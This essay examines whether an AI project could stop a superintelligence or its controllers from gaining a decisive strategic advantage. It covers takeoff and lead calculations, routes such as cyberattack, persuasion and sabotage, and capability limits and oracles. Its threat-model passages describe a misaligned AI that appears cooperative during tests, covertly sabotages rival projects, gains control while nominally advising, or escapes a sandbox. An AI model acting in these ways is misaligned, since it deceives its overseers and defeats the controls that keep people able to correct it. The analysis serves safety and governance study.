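# Whether an AI Project Could Prevent a Superintelligence from Gaining a Decisive Strategic Advantage

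## What a decisive strategic advantage is and who could hold it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), defining it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. He was thinking above all of a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The first such system might gain so large an edge over every rival that nobody could afterwards stop it or the people directing it. Anyone who sets out to build one therefore has to consider how a project, meaning the company, state programme or joint body that develops and runs an advanced AI, could prevent any single system from gaining that advantage.

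Who could gain a decisive strategic advantage depends partly on how long takeoff lasts and how large a lead the front project has. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence, and a lead is the time, usually measured in months, by which one project is ahead of the next. A six-month lead matters little if takeoff lasts twenty years, but it may matter a great deal if takeoff lasts three months.

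A decisive advantage has to belong to something that acts as one, so superior ability alone is not enough. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a set of notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, points out that the copies of an AI could together outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because different parties might control different copies. It is less settled how complete the superiority must be. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, tightens Bostrom's definition to a demanding standard, which requires effective countermeasures against every possible move by the opponents.

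A holder that used the advantage to remove every rival would create a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it controls major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship would be a singleton, but so would a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and otherwise left people alone. Bostrom thought a good singleton could end arms races and solve other problems that independent powers cannot. The danger is that if a singleton went bad, there would be no other states to overtake it, invade it or take in its emigrants, as there are when an ordinary state goes bad.

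Bostrom also thought that a singleton with good enough surveillance and security technology might be perpetually stable, and much of the case for prevention depends on that possibility. People can usually undo a mistake about who holds power within a few decades, but they might never be able to remove such a singleton.

### The American nuclear monopoly

A decisive strategic advantage depends on what everyone else has at the time. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

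The usual modern example is the American monopoly on the atomic bomb, which lasted from the Trinity test on July 16, 1945 to the first Soviet test on August 29, 1949 (dates from Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*). Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter, describes two ways the United States might have used this monopoly to create a singleton. One was to build up its arsenal and then threaten, or if necessary carry out, a first strike against the Soviet nuclear programme. The philosopher Bertrand Russell at times supported a preventive war of this kind, and the mathematician John von Neumann advocated one. The other was to bring about a world government. The Baruch Plan of 1946 was a gentler variant, under which the United States would have ceded its nuclear capacity to a United Nations agency and the permanent members of the Security Council would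 have given up their veto on nuclear matters. Stalin saw that the Western side could outvote him, and the plan collapsed.

The military record gives good reason to doubt that the first route was open. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026), a study of the period's war plans, calls American atomic power before 1950 largely a "paper tiger". The Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* lists 2 bombs in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. In 1947 the Strategic Air Command, which would have delivered them, had only twenty-two bombers that could carry one. Crews would have had to fly one-way missions to some targets, and the folders meant to guide them were out of date and often wrong. Battle also counts 250 Soviet and Eastern European divisions in 1948 against fewer than 20 Western ones.

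American officers reached a similar view. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, which Harmon, Rice and colleagues wrote for the Joint Chiefs of Staff in May 1949, assessed a plan to attack 70 Soviet target areas, mainly with atomic bombs, in about thirty days. Their instructions let them make the generous assumption that every planned bomb would arrive on target. On that basis, they expected up to 2.7 million deaths and a loss of 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industrial capacity, which the Soviet Union could eventually repair. They did not expect the bombing alone to make the Soviet Union surrender. They also thought Soviet forces could still advance rapidly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, although fuel shortages would weaken them later.

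The committee did call the advantages of using the bomb early "transcending". It examined only the opening phase of the campaign, so its findings do not prove that the United States would have failed in a longer war. But they are strong evidence that sole possession of the most powerful weapon in the world was not enough. Relative strength also mattered. By 1952 the United States had 841 bombs, about five times as many as in the last year of its monopoly, but it was probably further from being able to dominate the Soviet Union, which now had bombs of its own.

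The analogy with nuclear weapons has limits. A bomb has no aims, and nuclear security ultimately depends on controlling people. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* observes that the makers of an advanced AI must also control a system that might outwit them.

### Three possible holders

A superintelligence, the people who command it, or the state behind them could hold a decisive strategic advantage. By contrast, nobody in 1945 worried that the atomic bomb itself would take over, and Grace remarked that a small group inside the American programme would have found it hard to dominate the world, even if the country as a whole could have.

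The AI itself would hold the advantage if it were misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its developers did not intend, and escaped their control. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) calls the expectation of this outcome the extinction doctrine, after the result its adherents most often predict. They generally hold that once a misaligned superintelligence is running, nobody will be able to regain control of it or change its goals.

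A state could hold the advantage if its AI stayed obedient. In what Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine, the first country to build superintelligence uses it to speed up both AI research and weapons development, until it can neutralise its opponents' defences cheaply and at little risk. This camp agrees with the extinction camp about how powerful the system would be. The disagreement is over whether its operators could keep it under control. (A third camp, the replacement doctrine, expects AI to take over much human work without allowing any one actor to prevail over all the others.)

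The state's control over its own AI is less secure than that picture suggests. Amadori and colleagues warn of "snap coups", in which whoever commands the system uses it to subvert the political and military authorities. An executive might do this, or an engineer who had planted a backdoor (a hidden way of taking control). Many people may work on a project while very few decide what it does, a distinction Grace takes from Bostrom. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the blogger pimpale asks whether a rogue employee could gain a decisive advantage by controlling the system for a few hours, or a military faction by holding it for a few days. The less time they would need, the less it helps that they would eventually lose control.

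A measure that denies the advantage to the AI may give it to someone else. Suppose a company makes its AI perfectly obedient, so that it acts only on orders that three executives have approved and never resists shutdown. The AI can no longer seize power, but the executives now command something like a vast staff of experts in hacking, persuasion and weapons design, none of whom will refuse an order or leak to the press. The company could instead train the AI to refuse orders that would concentrate power. That protects everyone else from the executives only as long as the AI's judgement is sound, and if it isn't, the executives are less able to correct the AI. A government that takes over the company inherits whichever arrangement is in place.

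It may also be hard to tell from outside who holds the advantage. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, imagines Google following an AI's strategic advice. The advice is good, and the firm grows too powerful for society to check, while code written by the AI secretly sabotages other people's AI projects. Google's managers are nominally the dominant power in the world, but the AI has been making the plans.

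### Catastrophe without domination

An AI could do enormous harm without being able to dominate the world. An AI that destroyed both civilisation and itself in one attack would never have held a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. Sotala therefore proposes a lower threshold, a "major strategic advantage", which he defines as technological and other superiority great enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. By a catastrophe he means serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, with ten million or more deaths.

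This widens the range of systems a project must worry about. An AI need not surpass people at everything to cross the lower threshold. It needs what Sotala calls crucial capabilities, and his main examples are social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. The level required depends on the defences, so the same system might be dangerous in one decade and manageable in the next. In an earlier post, *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff*, Sotala argued that a modest edge in one such field might be enough for domination. His example is an AI that releases plagues, then uses legally bought drone factories to build its own infrastructure. Building that infrastructure is the harder part. An AI that still depended on power stations with human staff would gain little by killing the staff, unless it believed that people were about to destroy it anyway.

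The lower threshold also means that a misaligned AI might act before it is sure of winning, contrary to the standard assumption that it would cooperate until then. Sotala considers two AIs, each of which could achieve domination if it prepared for long enough. The longer either one waits, the more likely it is that the other moves first. Each therefore has a reason to act when its overall chance of success is highest, even if that chance is slim. In a world with several roughly equal AIs, it might be that none achieves domination, but there could still be a series of failed attempts, each killing a very large number of people. Sotala adds that such disasters could weaken the institutions needed to contain the next system.

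Preventing a decisive strategic advantage is a narrower goal than preventing an AI catastrophe, and some ways of pursuing it could make a catastrophe harder to prevent.

### What prevention requires

A project can prevent a decisive strategic advantage only if it sees the danger in time, it can still stop, stopping does not let a rival take the same position, and the restraint lasts.

Nuclear weapons were easier to detect than a superintelligence would be. After the Soviet test in 1949, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive samples on paper filters. Even then, some senior American officials did not believe that the American nuclear monopoly was over, according to the Modern War Institute. No comparable instrument exists for superintelligence, and people may recognise it only gradually. A project can test its own models, so it is better placed than a foreign government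 to notice the danger, but a misaligned system would have reason to appear cooperative during those tests.

Developers can lose the ability to stop an AI well before any open conflict. Sotala lists several reasons they might willingly give an AI freedom to act, including competitive pressure and misplaced confidence that it is safe. An AI can also gain control while officially only advising. If its advice has never been wrong, nobody may want to risk their job by going against it.

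The usual objection to stopping is that a rival could take the lead. If a project with a four-month lead pauses for six months, it may only change which project builds superintelligence first. Asterisk notes that a similar worry was crucial to American choices during the nuclear monopoly, which depended on predictions of how soon other countries would have the bomb. But this objection can justify almost any amount of haste, and haste has its own risks. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) argues that the atomic bomb brought the United States unparalleled influence, but that the arms race that followed brought the country closer to destruction than it had ever been.

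Restraint also has to last, which may be the hardest condition to meet. Takahashi describes a world in which treaties or other political factors keep every AI below the level of a decisive advantage, but a shift in power among the developers or an act of terrorism could still allow a singleton to form. If Bostrom is right that a singleton might be perpetually stable, restraint has to hold indefinitely, because the result of one successful attempt at domination could be permanent.

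A project can do a good deal by itself to notice danger and to keep the ability to stop. It has much less influence over its rivals, or over its own successors in ten years' time. The main options differ in how far they depend on other people:

- limiting what the system can do, for instance with a capability ceiling, an upper limit on how able it may become;
- slowing the use of AI to build stronger AI;
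- releasing a system in stages and sharing access to it;
- keeping several AI systems in balance, so that none can overpower the rest;
- agreeing on limits with other developers, with laws behind the agreement;
- relying on agreements between states, along with some means of checking them;
- restricting what the project's own leaders can do with the system.

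## How a technical lead could become decisive

To dominate others, a project that is three months ahead of its nearest rival must first turn that lead into a large gap in capability, and then turn that gap into power over people who resist. It must do both before the rival catches up or finds another way to protect itself.

### How a lead grows

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes the speed of takeoff with a simple relation:

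rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. It comes from researchers inside the project, from outsiders through their published work, and eventually from the AI itself. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for a further unit of improvement. It is high when the easy ideas have run out or when every advance requires a new data centre, and low when a system has plenty of hardware and lacks only one algorithm.

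Nobody has a unit for either quantity, so the relation cannot predict a date. It does show what changes once an AI does most of the research on itself, because optimization power then grows with the system's own intelligence, *I*. What follows depends on recalcitrance:

- If recalcitrance rises in proportion to *I*, the growing difficulty cancels the AI's growing contribution, and intelligence increases by the same amount each month.
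- If recalcitrance stays constant, the rate of improvement is proportional to *I*. Growth is exponential, with a fixed doubling time.
- If recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to *I*, the rate is proportional to *I*², and each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

Exponential growth is enough to make a constant lead more valuable. Suppose two projects follow the same path, capability doubles every *d* months, and the follower is *L* months behind. The leader is then 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable as the follower.

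| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Every 6 months | Every 3 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2 | 4 | 64 |
| 12 months | 2 | 4 | 16 | 4,096 |

A three-month lead is worth a factor of 1.2 if capability doubles once a year, and a factor of 8 if it doubles every month. The follower need not make any mistakes for this to happen. (Waiting periods, during which a developer may not use a new model to improve later ones, are an attempt to keep *d* long.)

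The gap widens more abruptly if each doubling takes less time than the last. If intelligence *I* grows at a rate proportional to *I*², it reaches infinity at a definite date. When the leader is *T* months from that date and *L* months ahead of the follower, it is 1 + *L*/*T* times as capable. With a three-month lead, it is 1.25 times as capable a year before the date, 4 times a month before, and about 31 times three days before. Physical limits would end the growth before that date, but the example shows how a second project might begin its takeoff before the first had finished and still end up far behind, which is Bostrom's view as Grace summarizes it.

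A system that does eight times as much research may give its owner much less than eight times the military strength, because capability is not a single quantity. The advantage also ends if the leader's progress levels off, since the follower catches up *L* months later and the ratio returns to 1. A three-month lead therefore gives the leader about three months to act, unless it uses that time to stop the follower.

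The size of the lead can also change. Grace lists several influences on it from Bostrom's chapter, including how easily ideas spread and whether being ahead makes it easier to stay ahead. She also notes that most of the AI's improvement comes from the rest of the world until the AI contributes more to it than everyone else does. Before that point, the rest of the world is probably improving about as fast as the leader. On this view, a large gap is more likely to open late in takeoff than early.

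Grace's readers disagreed about how quickly a follower could copy the leader. One argued that a government with access to the leader's code could simply run it. Another replied that the follower might be slow to accept that its own approach was losing, and that the code might depend on the leader's hardware. If capability doubled every month, two months of hesitation would set the follower back by a factor of four.

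### Whether a gradual takeoff would prevent it

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one project could get far enough ahead even if takeoff is gradual. Many people who expect a gradual takeoff doubt this, because they expect progress to spread through trade, copying and theft, as it did during the Industrial Revolution, with coalitions forming against whoever is in front. Kokotajlo accepted this picture of takeoff and assumed a future like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster. He still gave at least a 30 percent chance that one project or one AI would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

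Kokotajlo's argument begins with military history. He guessed that, on several occasions in the past three hundred years, the strongest nation would have had an advantage equivalent to 400 Elo points over the entire world of thirty years earlier. In chess, a player with that advantage wins about 90 percent of the time. He imagined the Germany of 1939 arriving in 1910, and noted that iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. A thirty-year lead would therefore have been decisive. If everything happens ten to a hundred times faster, a lead of between about four months and three years should be enough.

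Kokotajlo used a toy model to show that a project could get that far ahead without out-innovating the rest of the world combined. In the model, each project publishes its discoveries or keeps them secret, and it can use all the public discoveries plus its own secret ones. The rest of the world may well discover more in total, but no single rival can use the secrets of all the others. The project with the most secrets therefore has the most discoveries to build on, and it makes new ones slightly faster than any other project.

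The leading project also has to keep its secrets long enough. Britain tried and failed to stop its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but Kokotajlo thought an economy leaks much more than an AI company does. He also expected research to speed up far more than leaks and spying, because people would still do most of the leaking and spying. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still did not have a bomb until four years after the United States. He pointed out that AI companies such as DeepMind had gone years without a profit, so a leader might not have to sell its best work to fund itself.

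Kokotajlo later found a serious flaw in this argument. He had treated a lead measured in secret ideas as if it were a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has 100 ideas its rival lacks, and the rival finds 100 ideas a year. The leader is then one year ahead. If everyone's research becomes ten times faster, the rival finds those 100 ideas in about five weeks, and the leader would need 1,000 secret ideas to stay a year ahead.

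He compared the projects to two cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway. If the cars are identical and one enters three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows but the time gap stays at three seconds. If nine-tenths of the first car's acceleration instead comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, the distance grows only slightly and the time gap shrinks sharply. Public research acts like the wind, so if a project relies mostly on other people's discoveries, its lead in months will shrink as takeoff speeds up.

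In the lead formula, *L* falls along with *d*. If both fall by the same proportion, *L*/*d* and the leader's advantage stay the same. The correction therefore removes the main reason to expect a gradual takeoff to widen the gap, but only for a leader that depends heavily on public research. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing about 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage. He also stood by the claim that a lead of a few months to three years would be enough. That claim is shakier than the toy model because it rests on one person's guesses about hypothetical wars between nations, which have armies that a company lacks.

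### Christiano's economic objection

The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a different objection in a guest contribution to Grace's notes. A new technology is usually most valuable when many people use it, so a small group that invents one tends to sell or license it. If the group keeps the invention to itself, it has far fewer people and much less money for research than everyone else, and the rest of the world overtakes it. War gives people more reason to keep secrets, but it also pushes them into coalitions that share technology on a large scale.

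Christiano calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. He added in the discussion that even then its output would be ten trillion dollars, a modest fraction of the world's total. If its productivity rose a thousandfold, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He considered such a jump conceivable but unlikely.

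The required jump depends on the starting budget. A project spending 100 billion dollars a year would need to become only a hundred times as productive to reach the same ten trillion. Christiano also suggested that a small company's share of the world's resources could jump from 0.01 percent to 90 percent if the capacity it already had for AI research suddenly became the most valuable resource in the world. He thought this unlikely too, particularly if other people saw the change coming and bid up the price of that capacity beforehand.

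His objection applies more to companies than to states. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano later agreed that a major power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily. Kokotajlo replied that he had always imagined a company gaining control of the American government through lobbying and political campaigns rather than fighting it. In his scenario, the company's own AI would probably have gained control of the company first.

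### How capability could become power

Diego Caleiro, one of Grace's readers, replied to Christiano that a project could dominate the world without outproducing it. It might need to control only the armies of the northern hemisphere, or it might steal what others produce. Christiano doubted this. He thought that AI looked, from the outside, better suited to productive work than to war, and that other people were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than to let it steal theirs. They disagree about how a project could turn an advantage in thinking into other kinds of advantage. Four routes come up most often, and they differ greatly in how long they take.

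Cyberattack is probably the fastest way to make a technical lead decisive, because an attacker can copy software almost for free and needs no factory. AI systems already have some of the necessary skills. In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and in December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use. A leader could use such abilities to steal money or a rival's model, or to extend its lead by damaging the rival's training runs. Ruling a country this way would be much harder, because owners can disconnect their machines and restore them from backups, and soldiers would still have their weapons if their network failed.

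New weapons are closer to what Kokotajlo had in mind with his steamships. A superintelligence might design a weapon in a week that would take human engineers ten years, but someone would still have to build it, test it and make enough copies to matter. Biological weapons need less industrial capacity than most, but they are more useful for killing people than for governing them.

Economic growth is slower still. If the rest of the world grew by 3 percent a year, a company that produced 1 percent of the world's output and doubled its production every year would need about seven years to match everyone else combined. Governments would have plenty of time to tax it, break it up or take it over. If the company doubled its output every month, it would need about seven months, but it would have to build mines, power stations and factories at an unprecedented rate.

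Persuasion could let a project use power that other people already have. Grace's readers discussed the conquests of Cortés and Pizarro, who each defeated an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards. The Spaniards had better weapons, but they also took rulers hostage, gained many local allies and unknowingly brought diseases to which their opponents had no immunity. Some readers concluded that the technical advantage had not been decisive by itself. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could have local allies too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions in which the AI advised one side on strategy and was in charge by the end.

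Caleiro added a less dramatic model, the Italian mafia, which runs legitimate businesses, controls part of the police and disrupts cooperation among the rest. An AI that kept its opponents from coordinating would face much weaker opposition than in Christiano's calculation. Another reader objected that an AI would need a long time to learn how to influence people, because books are of little help with it. This objection is much weaker now that language models have learned from enormous amounts of human writing and talk to people all day. But directing a government against its own interests is much harder than persuading individuals in conversation, and any estimate of how far an AI could get is largely a guess.

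### Nuclear weapons, factories and other people's AI

To retaliate against a more technologically advanced attacker, a state with nuclear weapons needs only a few warheads, and some way of launching them, to survive the first attack. If it has 300 warheads able to reach the attacker, and the attacker can destroy or intercept 98 percent of them, six still arrive. The attacker also has to disarm every hostile nuclear power at roughly the same time, without having rehearsed the whole operation against a real opponent.

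Superintelligence might help a leading project disarm a nuclear power by finding submarines in sensor data, improving missile defences or breaking into command networks. But nuclear states have prepared for the loss of their command networks. Each British prime minister writes letters that tell submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The letters are kept in safes on the submarines, where a computer intrusion cannot change them. To disarm a nuclear power, the project would probably need reliable defences or detection equipment on a large scale, and it would have to build them while its rivals watched.

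Deterrence has gaps, though. A government can credibly threaten nuclear war over an invasion, but hardly over a rival's economic growth or an AI's influence on its ministers. The threat may also work less well against a misaligned AI than against a state, because the AI has no population to protect, although it would still need electricity and chips, at least until it could make its own. A country's missiles also don't help against an AI that gains control inside that country. Nuclear weapons make open conquest much harder, which makes a decisive advantage more likely to come through persuasion or gradual dependence.

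Production times are an obstacle to almost every route that needs physical force. Even during its nuclear monopoly, the United States built up its stockpile slowly. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941 and, despite wartime urgency, did not reach a rate of about one aircraft an hour until 1944. A factory for advanced chips usually takes several years to build and equip. An AI could plan such work better, coordinate it around the clock, and convert existing factories instead of building new ones, but it would still have to wait for machine tools to arrive and experiments to finish.

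The leader has to get through these delays before its lead runs out. If turning capability into overwhelming force takes two years, a six-month lead is not enough, however large the factor in the table. The leader would have to lengthen its lead, for example by damaging the follower's project, or rely on routes that take only months. Rivals who saw the leader preparing might sabotage its data centres in turn. Kokotajlo's range of leads allows for faster technological progress, but it does not show how much of the military work would speed up along with the research.

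The defenders would also have AI. Suppose that the leading project runs 20 percent of the world's AI hardware and everyone else runs the other 80 percent. If strength is the amount of hardware multiplied by the capability of the software, the leader needs software four times as capable to equal the rest. A six-month lead would provide that if capability doubled every three months, but not if it doubled every six months. This calculation may overstate the defenders' strength, because it assumes that they all work together and ignores that an attacker may need to find only one weakness among the important systems they must protect. It may also understate their strength, because they can spend years securing their systems before any attack.

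### How fast AI research is speeding up

Until recently, people could only speculate about *d*. Developers and outside evaluators now publish estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research, although they disagree about how to measure the speedup.

The most thorough study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's best estimate from Anthropic's main capability index is a speedup of 1.9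 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Lorica also notes that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are treated, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. METR suggested that this drop may occur because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

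Readers cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions are some evidence for Kokotajlo's scenario, in which the leading companies "go quiet" and hoard their discoveries. If Anthropic is right about the value of that information, its progress no longer comes mainly from ideas that everyone shares.

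Doubling the pace of progress does not make a small lead decisive. If it means that capability doubles in half the time, it squares the leader's advantage, so a lead once worth a factor of 1.2 is now worth about 1.4. Many observers worry that faster progress might itself speed up further progress. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, tried to estimate how much AI must be helping individual researchers for the overall pace of progress to double (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

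AI progress comes from both more training compute and better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If compute used to supply between a third and a half of all progress, algorithms must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

Next, researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own labour. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that research output is proportional to the square root of their product. If the computing power for experiments does not speed up, making research two to three times faster takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Finally, faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. She roughly estimates that labour must increase by a factor of 10 in total. Anthropic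 employees informally estimate that they get a benefit of about 12 times from internal models.

Each step rests on an assumption that could easily be wrong, and employees' impressions of their own productivity are weak evidence. Still, the calculation shows why a tenfold improvement in labour might only double the pace of progress, and that computing power for experiments and the growing difficulty of finding ideas would limit further acceleration. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year. However, Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which outsiders would need to judge that finding.

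In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated the company's internal data and expected Claude to be leading research there by mid-2027. A few months of data are a poor basis for that forecast, particularly if the remaining work is the hardest for AI.

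Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the research group Epoch AI gave six leading models eleven realistic tasks from its own work, and none could reliably meet its standards. The best models did well at coding and data analysis but fell short when they had to design informative experiments or interpret the results. This is some evidence that a laboratory could get much more code out of such models while its researchers still decided what was worth trying.

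Anthropic's public statements have lagged slightly behind its private ones. In August 2026, it reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a confidential version of that report called it plausible that the overall effect was larger, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. This matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's models of July 15 posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

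Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, though some parts of the work were becoming automated with people still involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute.

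On November 29 Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Google had by then released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process could run without people.

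Both accounts could be true. If ideas are becoming harder to find, AI might be doing much of the work of keeping progress at its old rate. A company can also release models more often without improving its best one any faster. Alternatively, the situation may have changed between October and late November. The sources also have different incentives, since one is an executive discussing successful products and the other is a safety report written by staff. The October report is the better evidence about the rate of progress because it assessed that question directly.

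### How large the leads are now

The leading American developers appear to be close in capability. Mantell and Stewart report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's general capability index on October 23, 2026, with 169 points. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 each had 166. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) placed Argon level with GPT-6 Astra on a separate index in late September, at 53 points. After newer models came out, Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) found Anthropic and OpenAI still roughly tied on its index in November.

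Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are further behind. In October, the best of them on Epoch's cybersecurity index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which scored 160. The top closed models scored 171 and had reached 160 six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of these scores come from only a few tests. A gap of six and a half months amounts to a factor of about 2 if capability in this field doubles every six months, and more than 9 if it doubles every two. A bank or hospital that defends itself with open-weight models would be at a much greater disadvantage in the second case.

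Published scores can conceal a lead because they cover only the models a company has chosen to show. Argon beat Google's previous large model by 23 points on Artificial Analysis' index, but that model was more than seven months old, and Google had released only smaller models in between. Some of Google's apparent recovery may therefore reflect when it released its models rather than when it made the progress. Similarly, Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump in capability followed by the old rate of progress, whereas the internal models show a sustained acceleration.

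The lead that could become decisive is the gap between companies' best internal systems, including unreleased ones. A company that used a new model internally for four months before release might look level with a rival that released its model immediately, but be four months ahead. Outsiders can currently estimate such a lead only when a company gives them access, and METR's access to Anthropic did not include unrestricted use of its unreleased models.

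## Limiting what the system can do

The most direct way a project can avoid building an AI that could dominate the world is to leave out some ability that domination would require. A project controls its own designs, so it can do this without waiting for rivals or governments. But it has to leave out enough to make the system safe while keeping the system useful enough to be worth building.

A developer can limit a system by withholding resources or knowledge, confining it to a role in which it does not act for itself, or stopping development at a certain level of ability. Containment instead keeps a system behind barriers such as isolated computers, which limit what it can reach but leave it just as able if it gets out. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to hold it, as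 Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

### Withholding resources and knowledge

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* uses the word "stunting" for limits on an AI's intellectual abilities or its access to information. A developer might run the system on slow hardware, give it little memory, or leave certain subjects out of its training data. Depending on the limits, the system might still translate documents, write software or plan deliveries.

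Limits on hardware are as easy to undo as they are to impose. Suppose a project runs one copy of a model at the speed of a human expert. A thief who copies the model and runs a thousand copies at ten times that speed gets ten thousand times as much work from it. The project could also lift the limit itself in an afternoon, and would feel pressure to do so whenever an important customer wanted more.

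Developers can limit the model itself by withholding knowledge during training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data of language models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering did not reduce the models' performance on unrelated subjects. The models also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). But they could still use the missing information when someone supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool might.

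These models were small, and the knowledge they lacked was mostly facts that a filter could find. Bostrom warned that a superintelligence might infer a great deal from very little, even from its own source code and the properties of its circuits. Programming and persuasion are also much harder to filter out than virology. Removing every account of people manipulating each other, for example, would mean removing most novels and a good deal of history.

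Bostrom recognized that an AI stunted too little may be clever enough to make itself cleverer, while one stunted too much is just ordinary software. Nobody knows how wide the range between the two is, or whether a system within it would be useful enough to justify the effort.

### Restricting the system's role

A developer could instead build a very capable system but only let it answer questions. Bostrom calls such a system an oracle. It has no bank account, no robots and no permission to send messages, and people decide what to do with its answers. It could still be very useful, for example by suggesting a drug, explaining why a turbine failed or proving a theorem.

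Even an oracle, which only answers questions, can affect the world, because people act on its answers. If it had aims of its own, it could give advice that served them. People are safest when an answer is easier to check than to find. A computer can verify a formal proof line by line, however clever the system that wrote it, but there is no comparable check on advice about how to win a war.

Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, propose a way to remove an oracle's incentive to manipulate its readers. After the oracle produces an answer, a random device occasionally hides it from everyone, and the developers later score the hidden answer against what happened. When people do read the answer, the oracle gets no score, so an oracle whose only goal is a high score gains nothing by influencing them. The method works only for questions that events will eventually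 settle, and it assumes that training produces a system with no other goal.

Even a perfectly honest oracle could give its owners a decisive strategic advantage. They might ask how to disable a rival's missiles, or which officials to bribe, and then act on the answers themselves.

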